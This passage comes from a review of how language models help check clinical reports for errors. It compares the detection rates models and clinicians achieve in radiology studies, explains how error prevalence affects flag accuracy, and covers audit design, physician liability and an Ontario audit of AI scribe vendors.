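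Results from radiology are mixed. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used real errors from reports that radiologists had later corrected, so its test is more realistic than one with planted errors. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* tested models on reports from Chinese emergency departments.

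| Study | Clinicians' detection rate | Models' detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Oncology summaries, planted errors | 47.8% | 35.6% to 97.8% |
| Gertz and colleagues, planted errors | 80.0% to 89.3% | 82.7% (GPT-4) |
| Zhou, Wei and colleagues, real errors | 80% (junior), 78% (senior) | 83% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Emergency radiology reports | – | 51.2% (best model, no worked examples) |

Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested two models without worked examples and reached the conclusion in their title, *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*. The models, prompts and kinds of error differ between these studies, so there is no general detection rate for a second reviewer.

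The average can also hide poor detection of the errors that matter most in generated text. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the radiologists overall, but it detected only 53% of the errors in which a report contained added content, compared with 89% for the best radiologist. The model might therefore help a hospital worried about hallucinations less than its overall result suggests.

If a draft EEG report consistently places left-sided sharp waves on the right, a model that reviews only the text will find no contradiction. Comparing the draft with the recording could reveal the mistake, but only if the reviewing system analyzes the signal differently from the system that wrote the draft. If both use the same discharge detector, they will probably make the same mistakes.

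The radiology review describes one attempt to use the images. A commercial program had flagged 898 reports for possible left-right errors, and only 36% of the flags were correct. Kathait and colleagues' system, ATARI, reached 97.4% accuracy using the text and 98.3% when it also queried the images. If both figures cover all 898 reports, the images added only about eight correct results. The test probably understates the value of images, because a report that names the wrong side throughout contains no inconsistency for the program to flag.

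Neurologists at Heidelberg University Hospital have proposed a framework for checking records against guidelines instead (Schubert, Soyka and colleagues, 2025, *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM*). Such a checker might flag a recommended examination that is missing from a note, which would help with omissions, but it could not detect that an examination recorded in the note never took place.

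### Flags, links and audits

A second reviewer usually flags doubtful statements for the clinician. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose a program checks 1,000 drafts, flags 90% of those with a serious error and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| Drafts with a serious error | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
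| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 53 (5.3%, as in the California pilot) | 48 | 95 | 34% |
| 200 (20%) | 180 | 80 | 69% |

If only 8% of flags are correct, clinicians may soon start dismissing them without looking. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, tried to reduce this problem by having a language model check 1,000 radiology reports in several passes. The number of reports that needed human review fell from 192 to 88, and the estimated cost of checking 1,000 reports, including reviewers' pay, fell from $9.72 to $5.58.

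*RadCLARE* describes a program trained on 1.4 million Chinese radiology reports. In a sample of 1,000 reports, the program found 437 of 506 errors, and 88.3% of its flags were correct, which implies about 58 false flags. The sample had about one error for every two reports, so a smaller share of the program's flags would probably be correct in a department whose reports contain few errors.

Linking each statement to its evidence makes checking faster. EEGAgent gives times for suspicious events, and ERIA keeps a record of its tool calls, but neither team tested whether these features help neurologists catch errors. Links help reviewers find invented findings more than omitted ones, because an omitted finding has no sentence to link. An EEG program could partly make up for this by listing the candidate discharges that the draft leaves out and any stretches of recording the program did not analyze.

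Hospitals can check how well their reviewers perform by auditing a random sample of signed reports. For EEG, the hospital would keep the original draft and have a second neurologist read the recording without seeing the draft or the signed report. The auditors could then calculate the share of the draft's errors that remain in the signed report, which measures all four steps of the review at once.

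Such an audit needs a large sample because serious errors are uncommon. If 300 drafts contained 16 serious errors and four of those errors remained after review, the observed rate would be 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 52%. The second reader will miss some errors too. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites evidence that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle errors with clinical consequences, and notes that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average. Hospitals that rely on review therefore need to give reviewers time to do it.

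### Who answers for a signed report

Under US malpractice law, a physician cannot delegate the duty of care to software. Practical Neurology's *Medical-Legal Issues Related to the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the treating physician remains responsible for decisions made with the software's help, and that liability does not pass to the vendor when the model is wrong. The law is less settled for hospitals and non-physician clinicians.

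The article advises neurologists to state in the record that they used generative AI and independently verified the result. This gives them a record of their oversight if there is a later dispute. For an EEG report, that statement would be accurate only if the neurologist had read the recording and not just the draft.

A California law, AB 3030, requires clinics to add a disclaimer to AI-written clinical messages to patients unless a licensed or certified clinician reads and reviews the message first. Liability and disclosure rules give clinicians a reason to check drafts, but do not give them more time or the missing evidence.

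The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) shows how much a public program can leave to the reviewing clinician. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, had approved 20 vendors of AI scribes. As part of the selection, every vendor's system wrote notes from the same two simulated visits, and medical professionals evaluated the notes. All 20 approved systems made errors:

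- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine invented information or treatment suggestions, including a statement that there were "no masses found".
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two visits, and six did so in both.

These figures count vendors, so they do not mean that 60% of notes contain the wrong drug. With only two recordings, one hard-to-recognize drug name could account for many of the 12 failures. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that the tests took place before the province recommended the scribes to doctors in 2024, so current versions may do better. However, the vendors produced the notes without an evaluator watching. They had to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

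Accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points (4%), while a vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 159 (30%). The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still reached the 371 points needed for approval.

OntarioMD, which was involved in selecting the scribes, issued guidelines telling doctors to review the notes, but the scribes did not have to make doctors confirm they had done so. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended requiring this confirmation. Supply Ontario agreed and said it would work with vendors to determine whether mandatory confirmation was feasible in future purchases. It also agreed to set minimum scores in technical evaluations but rejected the advice to give more weight to accuracy, security and bias.

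Mandatory confirmation would show who had accepted the note, but not whether they had read it, because a doctor can confirm a note without reading it, just as they can sign one. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), the auditor general's office follows up on its recommendations after two and five years. Comparing a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits before those follow-ups could give Ontario more useful evidence than a count of confirmations.
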